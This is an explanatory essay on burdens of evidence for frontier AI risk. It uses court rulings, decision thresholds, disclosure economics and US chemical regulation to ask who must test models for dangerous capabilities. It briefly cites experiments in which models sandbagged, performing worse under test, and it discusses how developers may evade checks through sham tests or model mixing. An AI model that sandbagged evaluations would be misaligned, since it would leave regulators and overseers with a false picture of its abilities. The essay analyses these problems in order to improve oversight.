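# Who Must Produce the Evidence That a Frontier AI Risk Is Real

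## What a burden of evidence is, and why AI developers hold the evidence

A burden of evidence is the duty to supply proof before somebody else will act on a claim. Courts assign such duties in lawsuits, and regulators assign them when they decide whether a chemical or a drug may go on sale. Governments must now decide who bears this duty for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. A frontier model might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, or to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. A law against releasing models with such abilities is of little use until someone establishes that a particular model has them. The company that built the model holds most of the evidence and usually decides whether anyone will run the tests that could produce more.

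### The legal terms, from one lawsuit

Suppose a patient sues her surgeon after a failed operation, claiming he was careless, and he denies it. The *burden of production* is the duty to put evidence forward. It normally falls on the patient, so if she brings no evidence she loses, even if the surgeon was careless. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the court once the evidence is in, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be, which in a civil suit means "more likely than not". The *default* is what happens when the evidence is inadequate, which here is that the surgeon pays nothing. The *trigger* is the event that creates his duty to pay, in this case a finding that he was careless.

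A law on AI models has the same parts. Suppose one country allows release unless an agency shows that the model is dangerous, and another forbids release until the developer shows that it is safe. If nobody has any evidence, the model can be released in the first country but not in the second.

Courts have decided real cases on such rules alone. Before *In re Winship* (1970) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a juvenile court judge had found that a boy stole $112 from a pocketbook. The judge admitted that he thought this more likely than not but was not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court reversed without any new evidence about the theft, because it held that the criminal standard applied to children too.

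The burden of persuasion also decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), Justice O'Connor described a "true doubt" rule that the US Department of Labor applied to claims for black lung, a disease of coal miners. Under that rule, the claimant won a tie. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, so miners with evenly balanced evidence lost from then on. The Court ruled this way because, as LexPlug's summary of the case explains, federal law puts the burden of persuasion on the party that asks for the order.

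*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) models how a court should assign the burden of production if it wants to minimise spending on evidence. In the model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party never presents any. If the patient has the burden, the expected cost is the probability that the surgeon was careless times the patient's cost of showing it. If the surgeon has the burden, the expected cost is the probability that he was careful times his cost of showing that. The court should choose the assignment with the lower expected cost.

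If surgeons are rarely careless, that favours placing the burden on the patient, since otherwise many careful surgeons would have to prove their care. If an instrument is found inside her, carelessness becomes likely and the balance shifts towards placing the burden on the surgeon. It shifts further if he can get the records more easily than she can.

If one frontier model in ten were dangerous, the formula would put the burden on the regulator unless its cost of producing the evidence was more than nine times the developer's. The regulator's cost could be that high, because an outsider with no access might have to build a comparable model in order to test one. The formula also leaves out much that matters for AI. Hay and Spier assume that both sides can get the evidence and already know what it contains, and they count the cost of presenting evidence but not the cost of deciding wrongly.

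### When a regulator should restrict a model

The standard of proof accounts for the consequences of deciding wrongly. Justice Harlan noted in a separate opinion in *Winship* that courts will sometimes get the facts wrong. A higher standard frees more guilty people and a lower one convicts more innocent people, so he argued that the choice between them should reflect "the comparative social disutility of each". The U.S. Supreme Court later wrote in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that the standard serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants".

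That idea has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the regulator has seen. Wrongly restricting a safe model costs C, in lost sales, research and useful applications. Wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs H. Restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. The expected cost of release is pH. Restricting is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

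p > C / (C + H)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the civil standard. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal, so their threshold is close to one. With frontier models, the worse mistake is usually thought to be releasing a dangerous model, which lowers the threshold. If that is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, so that C = 1 and H = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

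Now suppose that, before any testing, 10% of models like this one are dangerous. With no further evidence the regulator should restrict, since 10% is above 5%. The developer then runs a test that wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and the result comes back clean. What the clean result is worth depends on how many dangerous models the test would have caught. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe:

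| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a clean result | 20 | 70 |
| Safe models with a clean result | 810 | 810 |
| Probability of danger after a clean result | about 2.4% | about 8% |
| Decision at a 5% threshold | Release | Restrict |

A developer's report should change the regulator's decision only if the test behind it catches more than about 57% of dangerous models.

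A regulator who reads only "no dangerous capability found" cannot tell which column applies. The catch rate depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. The developer knows how much effort that was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, also cites experiments in which models performed worse under test than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. It adds that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources.

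If the starting probability of danger is 3% instead of 10%, the model may go on sale untested. A clean result would then gain the developer nothing, while a flag from the better test would raise the probability to about 20% and take the model off the market. This is one reason a company may prefer not to test.

This arithmetic needs a starting probability, and critics doubt that anyone has one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a physicist can model an asteroid, but human extinction through AI has no comparable past events or reliable theory. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put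 it at 0.38%. The experts' high-end estimates were at least a hundred times the forecasters' low-end estimates. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extend the objection to C and H. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost to a restriction, and that some restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that catastrophe estimates have little empirical support and recommends tools for handling uncertainty that do not need a single probability.

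The objection is strong against anyone who puts a guessed number into the formula and reads off a policy, but it is a weaker reason to drop the rule. A regulator who allows a model's release and cares about expected costs is acting as though p were below the threshold, whether or not anyone writes p down. The extinction forecasts also concern a much vaguer question than whether one model can guide a novice through one laboratory procedure. Testers can gather evidence on that narrower question if they have access to the model.

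### What only the developer has

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found seven things that the company has and its opponent usually lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The list also applies, with little change, to dangerous-capability testing.

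The developer holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders mostly get black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers. The public version is also the wrong one to test for danger, because the developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and may have added filters. When it refuses, testers learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. They therefore want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and only the developer can supply it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest level, testers get black-box access, limited information and very little time, which the paper rates as providing only basic assurance.

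Training data and documentation show how a model was made. The data can directly affect how dangerous the model is. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Developers also know which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this information private, and some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and security. Developers also hold the usage logs, which record what people ask a model to do and how it answers.

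Cen and colleagues think the last three items get too little attention. A tester with full access to a model still needs people who understand it, chips to run it on and software to manage the experiments. The *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, ran into this problem. OpenAI gave the news organisations two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After they had spent more than 150 hours on the search, the programs and search results stored on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

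Outsiders can't easily build their own copy either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest training runs are on course to pass $1 billion by 2027. They also note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones those companies sell. Outsiders can't test these unreleased systems as they can a public model, and may not know there is anything to ask for.

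A company can demand a reason for access that the outsider cannot give without already having access. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof". Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to match DNA. Defendants have asked to see its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one refusal, a California court relied on published studies of the program, although the program's developer had a financial interest and had produced much of that evidence.

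A New Jersey court reached the opposite decision in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defence could cite a different DNA program built on the same method. An audit of that program's code had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The defence had this example only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the disclosure of that program's code.

They propose treating different kinds of access as partly interchangeable. A company that will not hand over a model's weights might let outsiders run supervised tests on its own machines, or release its internal results along with enough computing power to check them. That seems workable where a judge can order the exchange, but a regulator with no legal power to demand anything has to bargain.

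### Four meanings of "known"

People who argue about "known risks" from AI often mean different things by "known." A company knows of a risk when its staff have found it, even if the finding appears only in one team's test results. A regulator knows when the company reports the finding or when the regulator's own testers find the risk. The public knows once someone publishes the finding. A court may also hold that a company should have known of a risk, even if the company never looked for it, because a reasonably careful company in its position would have found it. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge.

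A rule that moves information from one of these groups to another may do nothing for the rest. A duty to report test results to a government agency does not inform the public, and a duty to publish them informs everyone only about tests that somebody ran. Constructive knowledge is the only form of knowledge that applies to a company that never looked. It is hard to use because the person bringing the claim must show what a careful company would have discovered, often by relying on the careless company's own records, which it may have chosen not to create.

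*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about employees who put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may read the email to a jury. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision, as a case in which internal messages about a risk helped to defeat the company in court. The paper argues that companies will tend to suppress such records where no law requires them.

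### Whether to wait for evidence

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may adopt rules that are useless or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to harm in the meantime. Waiting is risky because the best models improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Part of the dilemma is scientific, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The rest comes from developers having information that policymakers lack, which a law could change fairly quickly.

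Since 2024, the dispute has gone by the name "evidence-based AI policy". Some participants want evidence of harm, or at least of added risk, before any new restriction. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk here means the danger AI adds beyond that of tools people already have.

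Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Because high estimates of the risk of catastrophe are used to justify such limits, they conclude in the 2024 essay, "The burden of evidence is thus asymmetric." They apply the same idea to rules on what AI companies may release in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say that for a restriction based on anticipated harm "the justification needs to be stronger". They would prefer governments to spend on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing hospital computers, which helps whether or not the threat comes from AI.

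Their principle sets a clear default, but the people who must justify a restriction are mostly outside the companies, and the evidence they would need is inside. The principle is also awkward to apply to catastrophes. As the newsletter Transformer pointed out in 2024, ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will have happened.

Casper and colleagues object more directly to a high bar for evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a record of safe operation is weak evidence about failures that have never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. They also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation, and quote S. J. Green,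 a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Their paper usefully distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer goes about it. A process rule might require the developer to register the model, assess its risks, let an outsider check the assessment or report serious incidents. They concede that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the evidence. They list 15 such process measures. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

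They answer the complaint that these measures are a slippery slope towards tougher rules by saying that such rules would follow only if the new information persuaded someone. That is a good answer where democratic debate is concerned, but it will not reassure a company that expects the information to appear in a lawsuit.

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, which held that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They found its research milestones too vague to act on. The two groups are closer on substance than their dispute suggests. The 2024 article already called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no definite role in them. The same group has since argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence by rewarding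 tests before release, requiring more disclosure and protecting outside researchers from legal action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also endorse "evidence-seeking policies", along with transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

Nearly everyone in the dispute will accept rules that produce evidence. They disagree about what a company may do in the meantime, and about what should happen if the evidence never comes. One compromise, which Transformer's essay recommends, is the if-then commitment, under which a developer must have specified protections in place if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Until then, the company faces no restrictions and only has to have a plan and test its models regularly. The essay recommends that governments require companies to adopt and keep such commitments, but let the companies decide the content for now.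 These commitments depend on tests that can detect the dangerous capability. If a company's test catches 30% of dangerous models, the other 70% will not trigger the required protections.

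## Why a company may choose not to measure a risk

A developer that must pay for protections whenever a test finds a danger has a reason to prefer a weak test, or no test at all. Customers can't be relied on to correct this, because a company's silence may only mean that it never looked for the danger. Economists once had a strong argument that customers would solve the problem without help from the law by treating silence as bad news, but it works only when everybody knows the seller has the facts.

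### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. Anyone selling a full box will say so, because it fetches the best price. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 will also disclose the number, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. Buyers can even work out the exact number from a vague label. They will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have claimed seven. The economist Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion in 1981, and the process is now called unravelling.

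Unravelling would make a disclosure law for frontier models unnecessary, but it works only if customers care about the danger. They would then assume the worst about any model sold without test results on, say, biological weapons, and developers would publish their results to avoid suspicion. Buyers in Grossman's example want apples, so they care what the seller discloses about them. With frontier models, most of the people at risk are not party to the sale. A firm that licenses a model to write software is unlikely to be the victim of an engineered virus, and may well prefer the more capable model.

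Buyers must also know that the seller has counted. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's price. One explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none.

Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples up to 100, and half the sellers have never counted. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average, so buyers no longer take silence as a sign that a box is empty. They will value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, the average across sellers who never counted and those who counted 41 or fewer and stayed quiet. Even if 90% of sellers have counted, those who found fewer than about 24 apples do better by saying nothing.

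### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Some firms have withheld bad results they already had, as with the chemical PFOA and with drug trials that their sponsors never published. The obvious response is a duty to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes how such a duty affects a firm's earlier decision about whether to test at all.

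In one model, each firm can pay to learn h, the expected harm from its product. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when customers know h, and let E denote the average over possible values of h. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests earns E[π(h)]. A firm that does not test earns π(E[h]), because customers believe that it does not know h and assume average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can hide a bad result, so it earns more than E[π(h)]. A firm that does not test earns less than π(E[h]), because customers suspect that it is hiding a bad result. Both differences make testing more attractive when disclosure is voluntary, so an enforced duty to disclose has the side effect of weakening the incentive to test.

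Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose makes firms reveal the bad news they have, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test and so brings out more good news. They could not find a simple condition that determines which is better. They do show that when disclosure is compulsory and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, so firms test too little. They add that if a government could control testing directly, it should certainly require disclosure as well.

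In Shavell's (1994) model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, people gather too much information when they may keep it to themselves, and compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if owners know more than buyers before they investigate. A frontier developer seems closer to this second case, because its staff have watched the AI model throughout its training and often have a fair idea of what a formal test would find.

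*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that risks detection and a fine if it withholds a finding. Stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state, unlike customers and private auditors, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. The state can use these powers to uncover a hidden test result, but only if someone ran the test.

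### Lawsuits that reward ignorance

Liability gives a company a reason to find out about the harm it may cause, since it would have to pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, voluntary and compulsory disclosure have the same effect, because customers who are sure of compensation don't need to know the risk. All of this assumes that injured people can win their cases.

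*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that people harmed by toxic chemicals often can't produce the evidence they need to sue. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause such an illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. A manufacturer that does none can generally avoid liability, because nobody else is likely to do it. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that tests and finds a long-term risk supplies the evidence for lawsuits against itself, which Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge".

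Careful research does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some American courts excuse a company whose research matched the best science of its time, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses where the case is heard. Even in a favourable court, a judge or jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short of that standard.

Wagner's remedy depends on separating questions that no practicable experiment could answer from those that remain open only because nobody has paid for an ordinary test. The first kind includes whether a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, a laboratory would have to feed the chemical to three million animals and keep three million more for comparison. Courts, which tend to blur the two kinds, make the plaintiff bear the uncertainty in both, while Wagner would make the manufacturer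 responsible for the ordinary tests.

Regulation can create the same incentive. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws fail to require companies to assess the harm they might cause, and then penalise companies that do assess it by regulating them further. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) proposes going beyond disclosure, with liability rules that make corporations investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

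### One release, with numbers

Suppose a developer expects to earn 100 units of money from releasing a model that has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. A test that would reliably find the capability costs 2 units. If the developer knows the capability is present, it must install safeguards that cost 40 units and prevent the harm. If the capability is present but undetected, the developer can expect to pay 30 units in liability.

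Under a duty to disclose only what it knows, the developer compares:

Test: 100 − 2 − (0.2 × 40) = 90

Do not test: 100 − (0.2 × 30) = 94

The developer does not test because it would lose 40 from a bad result, which is more than the 30 it would lose from an undiscovered danger. Making the test free would not change this decision, since testing would still yield only 92. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined the case of free testing in 1985.

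The calculation may be different for society. Suppose the danger would do 200 of harm and the victims have a 15% chance of recovering their losses, which is one way to arrive at a liability of 30. Releasing the model untested then costs society 40 on average, while the test and any safeguards it leads to cost 10. The developer skips the test because that leaves it 4 better off, even though testing would save society 30.

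If the default instead requires safeguards on an untested model, not testing yields 100 − 40 = 60, so the developer tests. But a sham test, which costs 2 and finds nothing whether or not the risk is real, yields 100 − 2 − (0.2 × 30) = 92, more than the 90 from a real test.

Most weak tests fall between the two. If a test catches a share c of dangerous models, the developer's expected profit is 92 − 2c. A test that catches 80% yields 90.4 and one that catches 30% yields 91.4, so every improvement in the test lowers the developer's expected profit. This incentive can weaken a test without anyone faking anything, because someone may simply decide that a few more weeks of elicitation are not worthwhile.

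### What each remedy does to the sums

The table sets the common remedies against the same release. The best choice for the developer is in bold.

| Rule | No test | Sham test | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only what is known | **94** | 92 | 90 |
| Untested models must carry safeguards | 60 | **92** | 90 |
| Liability for any undetected danger rises to 60 | 88 | 86 | **90** |
| Liability rises to 60 for untested models only | 88 | **92** | 90 |
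| Immunity for anyone who reports a test result | 94 | **98** | 90 |
| Safeguards by default, tester not chosen by the developer | 60 | not available | **90** |
| State runs and pays for every test | not available | not available | **92** |

Higher liability is the only remedy here that makes a developer want a good test for its own sake. The developer prefers a real test to no test only if expected liability exceeds 50, and to a sham test only if it exceeds 40. If the harm is 200, expected liability exceeds 50 only when victims have a better than 25% chance of recovering their losses.

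*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company releases a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm. According to the paper, the company could plausibly be liable under existing American law. But the paper also points out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, and that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Cases can also take years or even decades. Liability is therefore weakest against catastrophes, which are the main reason for testing frontier models.

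A court can partly solve the problem of proof by drawing an adverse inference, which means treating missing evidence as a point against whoever should have produced it. Wagner cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. A county inspector had notified the hotel of its safety violations three times, but it still had no lifeguard, so nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court found for the family without any evidence of why the two had drowned.

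Wagner proposes a presumption that an untested chemical caused the plaintiff's harm. The plaintiff would first have to show that the manufacturer had not done minimal testing, that she was exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that she suffered a serious harm the product might have caused. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the product did not cause it. Companies would get five to ten years' warning. Such a rule would put more pressure on a developer than the table shows, because it also exposes harmless untested models to liability. If each harmless untested model faced an expected cost of just over 5, the developer in the example would prefer a real test to no test, even if liability for dangerous models stayed at 30.

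The weak point in Wagner's proposal is its standard for minimal testing. She would begin with one or two short-term laboratory studies, and she accepts that a manufacturer with a worrying early result would have little legal reason to do more, since plaintiffs would still lack the research they need to win. She prefers a clear rule to a refined one. That trade is reasonable for chemicals, where a standard laboratory screen gives few false alarms, but less so for frontier models, where test results depend so much on elicitation.

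A safe harbour protects a company from legal consequences if it meets a stated condition. If the company only has to report a result, the sham test in the example becomes worth 98 and the rule does more harm than good. Wagner avoids this by reserving immunity for manufacturers that publish results from a comprehensive set of tests showing a low risk. A safe harbour could instead reward companies that report bad results. In the example, the cost of a bad result would have to fall from 40 to below 20 before the developer volunteered to test. Waiving the safeguards would defeat the purpose, so the help would have to take another form, such as public money towards their cost.

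Having someone other than the developer choose the tester addresses the problem of sham tests. *Test Design* supports this remedy with an economic model in which simple pass/fail certificates tend to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a social planner could do better by raising the standard. But an independent tester doesn't help if the developer can decline the test and still earn 94, so the remedy also needs the safeguards default. It also needs a rule giving the tester access to more than the public version, since a test of that version alone would be close to a sham.

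State testing leaves the developer no choice about whether or how to test, but the state may be too slow. According to Wagner, each federal study of a single chemical took about six to eight years, longer than the commercial life of a frontier model. When the state prescribes tests but leaves companies to run them, the tests can be too narrow. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

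### Mixing two bad models to pass

A developer may be able to get a bad model through even if the tests are genuine and an outsider runs them. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator who can see only a model's behaviour can design rules that keep out every company that breaks the requirement and keep in every company that meets it.

In their scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence ties how much the company may earn to its model's test results. The regulator wants a company with a failing model to expect to lose money or at best break even, so that it chooses not to enter. A company with a passing model should expect a profit. The regulator starts by assuming that a model fails, so the company has the burden of proof.

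Their main theorem says that such a scheme exists only if the failing results form what mathematicians call a credal set, and that it always exists if they do. Roughly, this means that if two models both fail, any random mixture of them must fail too. (The set must also include its own boundary, which matters less in practice.)

A company could answer half its requests with one bad model and half with another, choosing at random. Under any licence, it would expect to earn the average of what the two models would earn separately, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. If the requirement counts the mixture as a pass, the regulator therefore can't design licences that admit the mixture and keep out both bad models.

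A company can pass an ordinary checklist without improving any of its models. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 95% of those about hacking. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 92% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined system refuses 96% of each kind and passes.

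Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can ban the mixtures as well, though this would turn away some companies that meet the stated requirement. Or it can replace the checklist with a single weighted average, which satisfies the theorem. The average looks unattractive for catastrophic risks, because a developer could make up for weak safeguards in biology with strong ones elsewhere.

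A company with a bad model may still submit it for testing if the test is known to pass some bad models. If a release is worth 100 and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad models, submitting one is worth an expected 5. A fee of 2 won't deter the company, but a fee of 5 will. A sham test passes every bad model, so the fee would have to equal the full value of the release.

The theorem is most useful for finding loopholes in a rule before anyone exploits them. It is less useful for analyzing deliberate ignorance, because it assumes companies already know how their models will behave.

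### Telling unwillingness from inability

A company may skip a test because it fears the result, or because the team has only two weeks before the release, too few specialists, or no method that anyone trusts. These explanations lead to different predictions, some of which outsiders can check.

If a company says it did not measure a risk because no method existed, that is the easiest explanation to check. It fails if a competitor had run the test on a similar model or an outside group had published a method. A lack of money or time is harder to judge from outside, but the company's other tests give a comparison. A developer that spent months measuring how well its model writes software, and two days on whether it can help make a pathogen, had the staff and computing power to test the pathogen risk for longer. It may still have had an innocent reason for its priorities, so the comparison is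 suggestive at best.

A company's response to an offer of free testing reveals more about why it hasn't measured a risk. A company that lacks money or staff should accept, while the developer in the example would refuse because even a free test leaves it worse off. A company might also refuse because it worries about security and trade secrets, unless the offer lets it supervise the tests on its own machines. If it refuses even those terms, innocent explanations are harder to believe.

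Changes in the law can also help show why companies don't test. If companies cut back on testing soon after a disclosure duty takes effect, while the cost and quality of the available tests stay the same, the duty is the likely cause. If a law instead bars untested models from the market, and tests that companies had called impracticable appear within a few months, the companies could probably have run them all along.

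A company sometimes reveals that it has been withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, then release figures showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. Those managers already had the figures and were withholding them. A developer that responded to an outsider's alarming test with milder results of its own, dated months earlier, would invite the same conclusion. A company that had never tested could not be exposed this way, because it would have no results to release.

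A company that chooses not to measure a risk is easier to hold responsible if it had promised to measure it. Wagner describes a case against the chemical maker Alcolac, which agreed with a regulator in 1980 to install monitors on some of its chimneys but never did, so nobody could say which chemicals the plaintiffs had breathed in, or how much. The court could blame Alcolac for the gap in the evidence because the company had agreed in writing to measure. A developer that has never promised to run a particular test leaves no such record.

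## US chemical law, where the regulator must show a risk before demanding tests

The chemical makers that Wagner accused of choosing ignorance were mostly obeying the law. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governs industrial chemicals in the United States, but not pesticides, food, drugs or cosmetics. It let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order tests of these chemicals and ban them. EPA rarely used either power over the next forty years because it had to produce evidence first.

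### Why EPA needed evidence to get evidence

The Act favoured chemicals that were already on sale. About 62,000 were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and their makers could keep selling them without testing them. A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it and hand over whatever test data it had, but did not have to run any new tests. If EPA took no action in those 90 days, the company could begin production.

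Before it could order tests, EPA had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it. The risk finding was circular, because discovering that a chemical might be dangerous usually requires testing it. Production volume can be established without toxicology, and some AI laws take a similar shortcut by covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But to show substantial exposure, EPA also had to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, how, and for how long. It had to estimate most of this because it lacked the resources to measure exposure to thousands of chemicals.

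The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) how often EPA had met the Act's conditions:

| What EPA wanted to do | What it had to show first | How often it had done so by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Order tests of a chemical | Inadequate data, a need for tests, and either a possible unreasonable risk or large production with substantial exposure | 185 of about 82,000 listed chemicals |
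| Limit a new chemical until its maker supplied data | Too little information to judge it, and either a possible unreasonable risk or large production with substantial exposure | Over 1,200 of 32,000 new chemicals |
| Restrict a chemical already on sale | An unreasonable risk, and that no less burdensome rule would be adequate | Five chemicals or groups of chemicals |

EPA officials told GAO that a single testing rule could take two to ten years. GAO had earlier estimated that each rule cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000, so proving that a test was necessary could cost about as much as running it. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals. EPA had also not listed the chemicals that needed no testing, so nobody could tell how many of the remaining 60,000 were harmless and how many the agency had not yet assessed.

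In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Toxicologists had agreed on six basic kinds of test result for a first screening. The EPA found all six for about 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

EPA tried to get round the problem by asking companies to test chemicals voluntarily. In 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that EPA could not replace the Act's procedure with informal testing agreements, so the agency devised enforceable ones, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. A larger voluntary programme, started in 1998, collected basic data on high-volume chemicals. Companies would not agree to test 300 of the chemicals on EPA's original list, which left the agency to write rules for those. Voluntary programmes work least well with companies that expect bad results. GAO observed in 2009 that the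 European Union, by contrast, generally makes companies supply the data.

Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals contained health or safety data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to run them. EPA instead predicted a chemical's toxicity from others with a similar molecular structure. In 2001, PPG Industries checked some of these predictions for polymers and found them highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for the growth of algae. More test results, including those that showed a chemical to be safe, would have improved the predictions. But a company that tested an existing chemical and found it harmless generally had no duty to tell EPA.

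EPA had more success when it could restrict a new chemical until the maker supplied data. The company then had to decide whether the tests were worth paying for. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 other notices, sometimes after learning that EPA planned to impose controls. Some of those chemicals may have been dangerous, but others may have been harmless products that would never have earned back the price of a test. Losing harmless products is a drawback of making companies produce the evidence.

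### Ten years of work on asbestos

EPA's most ambitious attempt to ban an existing chemical targeted asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral that can cause lung cancer. The agency began work in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989, EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

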